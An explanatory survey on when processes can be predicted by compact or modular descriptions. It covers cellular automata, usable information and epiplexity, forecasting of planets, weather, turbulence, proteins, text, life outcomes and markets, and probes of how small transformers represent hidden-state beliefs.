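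In two dimensions, the wires of a circuit can't cross, and fast parallel methods exist for circuits of this kind without crossings. Moore conjectured that the two-dimensional majority rule has a fast parallel method too. In October 2026, *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* proved that it doesn't, unless P equals NC. It is still easy to predict that every finite grid under this rule will end up either fixed or alternating between two patterns, but it is hard to find out which patterns they will be.

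### Observers with limited computing power

Shannon's measures assume an observer with unlimited time to calculate. By those measures, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original does, provided that the key can in principle be worked out from what the observer has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead choose a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

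I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in the set V can achieve with access to X, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual value of Y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without access to X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose X is a pair of fair coin tosses and Y is 1 when they differ, as in Rule 90. X determines Y, so the mutual information is one bit. But if the observer can only use predictors that add up separate contributions from each toss, the usable information is zero, because neither toss alone helps predict Y. If the observer is also given the product of the two tosses, it can predict Y perfectly. Calculating the product therefore adds one bit of usable information, although no calculation can increase mutual information.

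Usable information also depends on which quantity is being predicted from which. It is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from their product. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea of usable information to representations inside learning systems, which may hold information in a form that a simple predictor can't use.

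### Structure that only a limited predictor needs

Usable information measures how well a limited observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn to make those predictions. Finzi and colleagues measure both. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. They call the program's length epiplexity and the average number of bits time-bounded entropy.

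For a sequence of fair coin tosses, the best program is very short and the data can't be compressed, so epiplexity is low and time-bounded entropy is high. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of a pseudorandom generator's output for an observer limited to polynomial time. If a generator stretches 128 random bits into a million, its output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, but to such an observer it looks like nearly a million random bits with almost nothing to learn. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which would imply P ≠ NP.

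Researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much the prediction error falls. If the error falls steadily from 2 bits per token to 1 over a million tokens, the area between the error curve and the final error is half a million bits, which roughly estimates what the network has learned. A more rigorous method, which trains one network to imitate another, usually gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could directly guide training.

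Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict rows of 64 cells 48 steps ahead under three elementary rules.

- Rule 15 copies each cell's left neighbour and flips it. After 48 steps the flips cancel, so the network only has to learn a shift. Both measures were low.
- Under Rule 30, the networks learned nothing. Time-bounded entropy was as high as possible, and there was no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces gliders that move and collide. Its entropy was moderate and its epiplexity was high, as the networks kept improving with more training.

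The Rule 30 result applies to these networks, not to every observer with the same computing budget. Simulating 48 steps takes 3,072 cell updates, less work than the smallest network does for each row. The formal definition covers all programs that run within the time limit, including this simulation, which is short and leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The choice of network decides the result for Rule 30, although Finzi and colleagues, who list it as a possible source of error, expect it to matter little in most cases.

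A second experiment shows how a limited predictor can gain from structure that a more powerful one doesn't need. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict Rule 54 directly 64 steps ahead and others to write out the row every four steps along the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a threshold of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues believe the direct networks had learned about gliders and their collisions, but they inferred this from the measurements without looking inside the networks.

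The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, so a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but no one could run it to the end. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

A limited predictor may also have to learn procedures that the process itself never uses. Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of a starting row from a network that had to predict the row after four steps of Rule 30. The network had to work out which hidden values fitted the cells it had already seen, whereas the process only applies its rule. As more cells were hidden, epiplexity rose and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially.

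Finzi and colleagues also compared text with images. By their formula, a network with unlimited computing power would learn about 90 billion bits from a trillion tokens of text, but only about 5 billion from a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. The formula relies on the rougher method and on extrapolating from trained networks, so the ratio between these figures is more informative than the figures themselves. Structure makes up only about 3 percent of the information in the text, and the rest is unpredictable detail.

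### Checking a claim of irreducibility

When a process is said to be irreducible, readers can check which prediction task the claim covers: the variable, how far ahead it is predicted, the allowed error, the starting conditions and the amount of computation allowed.

1. Whether the evidence covers the cases that matter. A proof about exact answers in the worst case may not apply to random starts, or to approximate answers and probabilities.
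2. Whether the claim rests on a proof, on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NC, or on failed attempts to find a shortcut. Failed attempts count for more if many capable people have tried.
3. Which predictors failed. A neural network may fail at a task that a ten-line program can do.

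## Applying the tests to real prediction problems

Most of the processes in the earlier sections were simple enough to classify by proof. People need forecasts for the seven problems below, but few clearly pass or fail a test, so each verdict applies only to a particular variable and forecast horizon.

| Problem | Closed coarse description? | Do the parts separate? | Is there a shortcut? | What stays unpredictable? |
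|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary motion | Yes, almost exactly | Yes, almost | Yes, for tens of millions of years | Positions after about 100 million years |
| Weather | Approximately | Only for a day or so | A large but constant saving | Daily weather beyond about two weeks |
| Turbulent flow | Only approximately, for averages | Poorly | None known for the details | Individual eddies |
| Protein structure | Yes, for the final shape of most evolved proteins | Often, into domains | Yes, if the protein has known relatives | Shapes that switch or never settle |
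| Written text | No simple one | Partly | For most words, but not for long calculations | Writers' choices and the results of long calculations |
| Life outcomes | For populations, not individuals | Not established | Would not help | Most differences between individuals |
| Market prices | For risk, not direction | Partly | Would not help | Whether prices will rise or fall |

### Planetary motion

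The earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, but forecasting its orbit takes only six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. Newton proved that a perfect sphere attracts distant objects as if all its mass were at its centre. Real planets bulge slightly, which requires only small corrections. Describing the state of all eight planets therefore takes 48 numbers, plus their masses.

The planets also nearly separate. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, and it never pulls on the earth with more than about 1/18,000 of the sun's force. If we ignore such pulls, each planet follows a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's equation gives its position on any date:

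M = E − e sin E

Here M is the time since the planet was closest to the sun, written as an angle that grows by a full turn per orbit, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and the angle E gives the planet's position. To solve the equation for the earth, we start with E = M and repeatedly replace E with M + e sin E. Two rounds give an accuracy of about one part in a million, whether the date is next week or a thousand years away.

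Over longer periods, the planets' small pulls on each other add up. In the eighteenth century, Lagrange and Laplace dealt with this by averaging over whole orbits, which in effect spreads each planet into a ring along its path. Planets take between 88 days and 165 years to go round the sun, but their orbits take tens of thousands of years or more to change shape. In 1989, Jacques Laskar used a modern version of this method to follow the solar system for 200 million years in steps of 500 years, whereas a direct simulation needs steps of a few days.

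Laskar found that errors in the planets' predicted positions grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the earth to the sun, after 100 million years. In 2009, he and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, changing Mercury's orbit by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1 percent of them, the orbit became elongated enough for Mercury to hit Venus or the sun. We can therefore estimate the chance of a collision over a period far too long to forecast the planets' positions.

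### Weather

The atmosphere has about 10⁴⁴ molecules. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes it with 84 numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds, at each of about a million grid points. The paper's neural network, FGN, forecasts the state six hours ahead from the two most recent states. The description is close enough to closure to give useful forecasts, but with about 87 million numbers it is hardly compact. Regions also can't be forecast separately for long, because a jet stream of 50 metres per second carries air more than 4,000 kilometres in a day.

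Learned models such as FGN now beat physical simulations on most measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces some of the best physical forecasts, runs both kinds. On 1 July 2025 it put into operation a learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes (ECMWF 2025). ECMWF reports that its learned models are more accurate for most quantities, both near the ground and higher up, with gains of up to 25 percent. However, the learned ensemble did worse on temperatures at a height of about 16 kilometres. An upgraded version replaced it in May 2026.

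Google's models have done especially well with hurricanes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September the models had predicted the season's hurricane tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Google's newest model, *WeatherNext 3*, makes hourly forecasts on a 0.1-degree surface grid (about 11 kilometres) and takes in recent satellite data directly.

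The evidence on rare extremes is less settled. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physical models did better than learned models on record-breaking events. In October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reported that newer learned models, which forecast probabilities, did better than physical models. It warns that some of the learned models' scores are probably too favourable, because it checked them against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which such models are usually trained.

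Learned models also take much less computation to run. FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's specialized chips. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports better scores than ECMWF's physical ensemble with one-sixtieth of the computation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites speedups of 10,000 to 100,000 times for other models.

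These figures measure different things, and they exclude training, which took 490 chip-days for each of FGN's four networks. Most learned models also start from an estimate of the present weather that a physical model helped to produce. And they reduce computation only by a constant factor. FGN takes 60 steps to cover 15 days and a physical model with ten-minute steps takes 2,160, but doubling the forecast length doubles the number of steps for both.

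Small errors limit how far ahead both learned and physical models can forecast. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), errors double in about a day in Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, and at a similar rate in physical models. In physical models, though, the smallest errors grow fastest, so halving a very small starting error adds less than a day to the forecast. These errors begin in storm clouds and spread to larger weather systems.

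Suppose the first halving of the error adds a day to the forecast, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on. Then even perfect measurements would never add more than two days. This is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect and the usual reason for expecting a forecast limit of about two weeks.

Learned models mostly don't reproduce this rapid early growth. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physical ensemble over five days. In all four, errors spread to larger scales as expected. One model, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's variation at scales of about 400 kilometres and didn't catch up. The other three started with about as much variation as the physical ensemble, whose variation was already at its maximum, so this comparison can't show how a tiny error would grow in them. The comparison is also limited to forecasts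 that began on a single day in June 2021.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how tiny errors grow in learned models and found that they grow slowly. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. To check this, they used an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on the full data. Errors also grew about eight times more slowly in the slow-variable networks than in the true system. These networks had learned the average effect of the fast variables but not their rapid error growth.

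The same paper reports a similar pattern in versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with a 24-hour step made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0, but tiny errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, as they do in physical models. The one-hour version's forecasts may fail sooner because it has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run adds an error. *FourCastNet 3* suggests this explanation for the slight advantage of a rival model that takes longer steps. The experiment with the artificial system is better evidence, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues could also add or remove the fast variables without changing the time step.

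That experiment also weakens the case for useful forecasts beyond 30 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* argues that the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks because errors that grow rapidly at small scales may have little effect on large ones. The argument relies on a learned model, which can make a system look more predictable than it is.

### Turbulent flow

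Engineers usually want averages, such as the drag on a car or the pressure needed to push water through a pipe. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the full flow, but solving them directly means following every eddy down to the size at which friction stops it. The number of grid points needed grows roughly as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its friction. At a Reynolds number of one million, which is modest for a car, that is about 30 trillion points.

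Using a coarser grid leads to the closure problem. Suppose half the fluid in one grid cell moves at speed 1 and half at speed 3, while all the fluid in another cell moves at speed 2. The average speed is 2 in both cells, but the average squared speed is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. The equations contain products of velocities, so the two cells will develop differently, and a description that records only the average speed fails the closure test. We could track the average square as another variable, but its equation contains average cubes, and so on without end.

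A closure model estimates the missing terms from the coarse variables. In 1963, Joseph Smagorinsky proposed treating small eddies as extra friction, with a viscosity of (CΔ)²S. Here Δ is the grid spacing, S measures how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and C is a constant, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. With a spacing of 100 metres, S = 0.01 per second and C = 0.17, the extra viscosity is about 2.9 square metres per second, nearly 200,000 times the true viscosity of air.

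Such models work because small eddies behave similarly in many flows, an example of universality. They are never exact, because eddies come in every size, with no gap between those the grid can resolve and those it can't. The formula above also only removes energy from the coarse flow, while real eddies sometimes return it. A better closure might need memory of the flow's past or some randomness, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest both for weather models.

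A model can forecast well and still get wrong how energy moves between scales. In the atmosphere, energy tends to move from small scales to large ones. Chen and colleagues found that NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for the large-scale flow, reproduced this movement. The three models with no built-in physics didn't, although they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up, meaning that the velocity grows without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a model then checked it in the proof language Lean. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth external force, which creates a shrinking vortex. Whenever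 the time left before the blow-up falls by a factor of a million, the vortex becomes about a thousand times narrower and its fluid moves about a thousand times faster. The vortex's energy falls by a factor of nearly a thousand because it contains so much less fluid.

The theorem rules out a proof that every smoothly forced flow stays smooth. Such a proof would have guaranteed that a fine enough simulation could follow any of these flows for as long as we liked. The theorem doesn't imply that forecasts of ordinary flows will fail.

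- Real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop applying before the vortex shrinks to a point. They also assume that the fluid can't be compressed, which is a poor approximation near the speed of sound.
- The proof needs a carefully designed force. Scientific American traces the idea of relying on the force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The theorem leaves open whether a flow can blow up without one.
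- Weather models use grids of kilometres and closure models that smooth out anything smaller.
- Blow-up is different from irreducibility. The vortex keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, and simple formulas give its approximate size and speed at any moment before the end.

In 2021, Robert Cardona and colleagues constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which a particle's path can carry out any computation, so no general method can decide whether a particle in this flow will ever reach a given region. But the flow takes place in a specially designed curved space, and no one has shown that ordinary turbulence computes anything.

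### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion per second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Cyrus Levinthal pointed this out in 1969 and concluded that proteins don't search at random.

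Simulating how a protein folds is possible but slow. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. We can skip these steps because the usual task is to find the final shape, which for most proteins doesn't depend on the folding route. Christian Anfinsen showed in experiments around 1960 that an unfolded enzyme could refold by itself and work again, so its sequence of amino acids was enough to determine its shape.

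Evolution provides information that allows a shortcut to predicting a protein's folded shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may not work until a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins, which suggests that they are close in the folded shape. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that won the 2020 structure-prediction contest, combines this evidence with what it learned from known structures. Its typical error for a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom.

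Proteins are often modular as well. Many large proteins consist of domains, stretches of perhaps 100 amino acids that fold on their own, and evolution reuses the same domains in different proteins. Predicting a domain's shape is usually easier than predicting how several domains fit together.

Protein folding is computationally hard in the worst case. Even in a simplified model with two kinds of amino acid on a grid, finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every sequence would imply P = NP. But evolution has kept natural proteins that fold quickly and reliably, because a protein that took years to find its shape would be useless to a cell.

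The shortcut fails when its assumptions are false. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to predict. Some proteins switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 such proteins, and 94 percent of its predictions matched one known shape but missed the other. We also can't learn from a predicted final shape how fast a protein folds or how it misfolds in disease, because both depend on the steps by which the protein folds.

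### Written text

If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character of English text would carry 4.75 bits. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English prose, and in 1951 he used the results to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used a language model to compress Wikipedia text to about 0.66 bits per character, not counting the size of the model, which had probably seen some of the text in training.

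Linguists have many coarse descriptions of text, but the obvious ones aren't closed. If we keep only the parts of speech, "she put the book" and "she read the book" look identical, but the first must be followed by a phrase such as "on the table" and the second doesn't have to be. Knowing the discarded words would therefore improve a forecast of which parts of speech come next.

The different things that a reader keeps track of separate to different degrees.

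- **Grammar** separates fairly well. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys" whatever the topic is. Most grammatical memory also lasts only until the end of the sentence.
- **Topic and speaker** change slowly, so a reader can treat them as fixed while following the grammar of a sentence. They are harder to separate from each other.
- **Facts** mostly add instead of multiplying. Someone can learn the capital of Peru without knowing the melting point of lead. But these are things a predictor stores permanently, whereas the modules of the earlier sections hold a state that changes with each observation.
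- **Arithmetic** has its own rules, which don't depend on who is writing. The surrounding text determines only which calculation to do.

Some words link the topic and the writer. Suppose a writer is equally likely to be British or American, and the subject is equally likely to be soccer or American football. The spelling "colour" is evidence only about the writer, so a reader's beliefs about the writer and the subject stay independent. But suppose the word "football" is nine times as common when a British writer discusses soccer, or an American discusses American football, as it is in the other two cases. After seeing it, the reader should give each of those two combinations a probability of 0.45 and each of the others 0.05. Each belief on its own is still 50–50, so a reader who tracked them separately would learn nothing from the word. Tracking them jointly keeps about half a bit of information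 about how they are related.

Predicting most words takes few successive steps of computation, and even long sums can be done in few. 4,996 + 5,003 is 9,999, but 4,996 + 5,004 is 10,000, so the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. Each column either starts a carry, passes one on or stops it. We can combine these effects in pairs, as we did with the symbols of the even process, and add two numbers of a thousand digits each in about ten rounds.

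Other calculations in text appear to have no shortcut. For example, a programming manual may print a program followed by its output, or a page about Rule 110 may give the value of a cell after a million steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that have very fast parallel methods, unless it writes out intermediate steps. If P and NC differ, such a transformer can't predict the value of a Rule 110 cell correctly in every case without writing out some of the work.

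In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle designed to be solved one step at a time. The solver starts with 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number of more than 600 digits. Rivest expected this to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot finished in 2019, after about three and a half years. Rivest could find the answer in a few thousand steps because he knew the large number's two prime factors. A sentence stating the answer is therefore extremely hard to predict for a reader without the factors, even though Rivest could easily write it.

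Such passages hardly affect a predictor's average score. A book of 500,000 characters, at 0.66 bits each, contains about 330,000 bits of unpredictability. If the book includes one cell of Rule 110 that the predictor can't work out, that adds only one bit to the total. A low average error therefore doesn't show that a model can do the serial computations that predicting text sometimes requires.

### Individual life outcomes

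In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American teenagers and their families, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent would lose a job (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half.

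The organizers scored predictions by R², the fraction by which a model reduces the average squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

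*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extends the test from six outcomes to 484, using the same study and up to 15,160 models per outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

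Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. These all change slowly or follow a regular course. For height, a model that used only sex and height at age nine did almost as well as the best model. Outcomes that combined several answers were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers, as we would expect if averaging cancels noise. These results come from half of the sample, and the methods don't include the newest models for tabular data.

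More data doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. All of them could use a survey with 987 people in the training set, and a selected group of 45 later also used government records on about four million people. The score was F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

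| Predictor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Records, basic demographic facts only | 0.19 |
| Records, language model or transformer trained on life histories | 0.57 |
| Records, best model | 0.59 |
| Survey, stated intention to have children only | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model | 0.76 |

Births were more common in the survey than in the records, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues got 0.63 for the survey, still slightly above the score for the records. Training on the records of more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the score. On the survey data, a model that used only people's stated plans scored 0.64, while one that used only basic demographic facts scored 0.25.

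Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck in conceiving, carrying a pregnancy and avoiding unwanted ones. A model given all of this information except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey. Biological chance therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.76 and 1. The rest could come from missing variables, poor methods or other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner.

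Totals are much easier to predict than individual outcomes. If a million people each have an independent 15 percent chance of having a child, the total will usually be within about 360 of 150,000. Real totals vary more because recessions and epidemics affect many people at once. A faster computer wouldn't help with either task, since no one has a rule for simulating a person's life.

### Market prices

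Suppose a reliable forecast shows that a share now worth $100 will be worth $105 tomorrow. Traders who believe the forecast will buy today, pushing the price towards $105 until little profit is left. In 1965, Paul Samuelson proved a version of this argument, in which price changes are unpredictable because traders already use everything they know.

Returns in real markets are slightly predictable. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020) trained several kinds of model on decades of data for nearly 30,000 American shares, and their best neural networks predicted the next month's returns with an R² of about 0.004. This is far below the scores for most life outcomes that people consider predictable, but it can still be profitable over thousands of trades.

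Publishing a pattern tends to weaken it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 variables that academic papers had used to predict share returns. Profits from trading on these variables were 26 percent lower between the end of a study's data and its publication than during the period studied, which suggests that some of the patterns were flukes. After publication, profits were 58 percent lower than during the period studied. We would expect this further fall if investors read the papers and traded on them.

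The size of price changes is much easier to forecast than their direction, because calm days tend to cluster together, as do turbulent ones. For exchange rates, Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev (1998) found that standard models predicted about half of the variation in daily volatility. A trader who knows that tomorrow will be turbulent still doesn't know whether to buy or sell, so trading doesn't remove this pattern the way it tends to remove patterns in direction.

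Risk also separates into parts. Describing how 500 shares move together takes 124,750 correlations, one for each pair. William Sharpe proposed in 1963 that each share follows the overall market to some degree and otherwise moves independently. His model takes only 1,001 numbers, two for each share (its link to the market and its own variability) and one for the market's variability. But shares in the same industry still move together, and the separation is weakest in a crisis, when most shares fall at once and investors need it most.

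### Features that favour modular and compact prediction

Seven cases can't establish a general law, but five features account for most of the differences between them.

- **Local or weak interaction.** Parts separate when they barely affect one another, as planets do, or when influence takes time to arrive, as in weather. Locality isn't enough by itself, since every cell of Rule 110 responds only to its neighbours.
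- **Separated time scales.** We can average over fast changes if they finish long before the slow ones matter. A planet goes round thousands of times while its orbit changes shape. Turbulence has eddies of every size and lifetime, so no such gap exists and closure models remain approximate. Near-decomposability depends on the same kind of gap.
- **Conserved quantities.** Energy and angular momentum limit where a planet can go, and they remain known after its position is lost. They help only if they bear on the question. The total energy of the air tells us almost nothing about tomorrow's rain.
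- **Selection for function.** Evolution keeps proteins that fold reliably, and writers usually want readers to be able to follow them. Such processes are easier to predict than arbitrary ones of the same size. The advantage disappears outside the selected cases, for example with a random chain of amino acids or a deliberately serial puzzle.
- **No reaction to the forecast.** A storm doesn't change course because someone predicted it, but traders act on forecasts and remove the pattern. Life outcomes can fall in between. If a school helps the pupils whom a model expects to fail, a good forecast may turn out to be wrong.

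Separated time scales seem to matter most for closure, and weak interaction for modularity. But neither helps a predictor that lacks the right variable. The best survey model did much worse when Sivak and colleagues retrained it without people's stated plans to have children, even though it still had the other survey answers.

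## Whether trained networks find the parts that are in their data

A process can have separate parts even if its predictor has none. A neural network trained only to forecast such a process may track its parts jointly or separately. To find out which they do, researchers have mostly trained small transformers on hidden Markov models, because they can calculate the ideal beliefs about the hidden state exactly and look for them inside the network.

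A transformer turns each token of a sequence into a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which adds a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adjusts each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts each vector into probabilities for the next token. Training changes the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next, and provides no information about hidden states.

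A linear probe tests whether we can read some quantity, such as a belief, from these vectors. Researchers run the network on many sequences, calculate the ideal belief for each, and use regression to find the weighted sums of the vectors' numbers that come closest to it. They usually report the fit as R², which is 1 if the sums reproduce the beliefs exactly. A high R² shows that the vectors contain the information in a simple form, but not that the network uses it.

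### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on a version of the Mess3 process that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and emits that state's own symbol with probability 0.85. A linear probe of the last layer reproduced the fractal that the ideal beliefs form. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the sequences, the probe put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the fractal by itself.

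Some readers found the result unsurprising. An ideal predictor has to track its beliefs about the hidden states, so any network that forecasts well should contain them in some form. Shai and colleagues replied in the online discussion that the linear form was one of the surprises, since the theory doesn't require it. Rick Goldstein later hand-built a transformer that predicts another process perfectly, even though a linear probe can't recover its beliefs. So training led to a linear form when other forms would have worked.

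In Mess3, the beliefs are closely tied to the next-token forecast. In the version above, the chance that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability that the current state is A. A probe that seems to find beliefs might therefore be finding only the next-token forecast, which training rewards directly.

A second process avoids this problem. RRXOR, described earlier, emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An observer who knows where the cycle starts gives even odds for the second bit whatever the first was, but has to remember the first to predict the third. Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but those between the next-token forecasts with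 an R² of only 0.31.

This answers the objection, but the probe had to combine the vectors from all layers because no single layer contained the whole belief. The last layer can discard anything that doesn't affect the next token, as long as later positions can still get the information from earlier layers.

A network can forecast well even when complete beliefs can't easily be read from its activity. Abdullah X (2026) trained tiny transformers on six families of hidden Markov models. Their average loss, the measure of prediction error used in training, was only 0.0138 above the lowest possible value, but their activity contained only partial information about the ideal beliefs. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts) reports preliminary evidence that the predictable gains from enlarging such networks are connected to changes in their internal structure.

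### How attention approximates the ideal update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how a one-layer transformer handles this difference. Its attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token it has seen.

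In the version of Mess3 from the earlier sections, which changes state more often, seeing an A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. If the A came one step earlier, its correction is 0.55 times as large, because the state may have changed since. After two As, adding both corrections to the starting probability gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, close to the correct 0.735.

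The error grows if the As continue. The sum approaches 0.926, while the correct belief approaches 0.818. After several As, another A is partly expected and should count for less, but each A adds to the sum as if it were the only evidence. In the network's activity after attention, Piotrowski and colleagues found the fractal that these sums would produce. The MLP then stretched and compressed it into the fractal of correct beliefs.

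The theory also predicts when a transformer needs more than one attention head. Each head computes its own weighted average. If Mess3 leaves its current state more than two thirds of the time, an A one step ago makes state A less likely now, and an A two steps ago makes it more likely. The corrections then have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with one head forecast such processes less well. In a network with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones.

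So the network has split the calculation into one contribution per token, a division that isn't in the process and that the step-by-step update doesn't use. An analyst who looked only for the ideal beliefs would miss this intermediate stage. The sums matched the network best when each state emitted its own symbol between 20 and 60 percent of the time. The experiments covered only very small transformers and the Mess3 family.

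### Five machines in one stream of tokens

The experiments so far show that networks can represent beliefs, but not that they separate beliefs about different parts. To test whether they do, Shai and colleagues (2026) used the process described earlier, in which five machines each emit a symbol and the five symbols merge into one token that doesn't show its components. There were 433 distinct tokens, including a marker for the start of each sequence.

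The main network had four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity. This count fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. By the same measure, separate beliefs about each machine take 10 dimensions and the joint belief takes 135. A network with a residual stream of 480 numbers had room for the full joint belief, but it also represented the machines separately.

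Shai and colleagues also tested whether each machine has its own directions in the residual stream, since a low count doesn't prove this. They varied one machine's symbols while keeping the others fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activity changed. The counts for the five machines added up to 14, while the count for their combined data was 12. The two numbers would be equal if the machines shared no directions, so the directions were nearly, but not completely, separate. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined count.

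The network begins to separate the machines in the table that converts tokens into vectors. After training, this table had about 12 important dimensions, two for each three-symbol machine and three for each four-symbol machine. The network also separated the machines when they formed a chain in which each machine's behaviour depended on symbols from earlier ones, and 10 dimensions then accounted for 95 percent of the variation.

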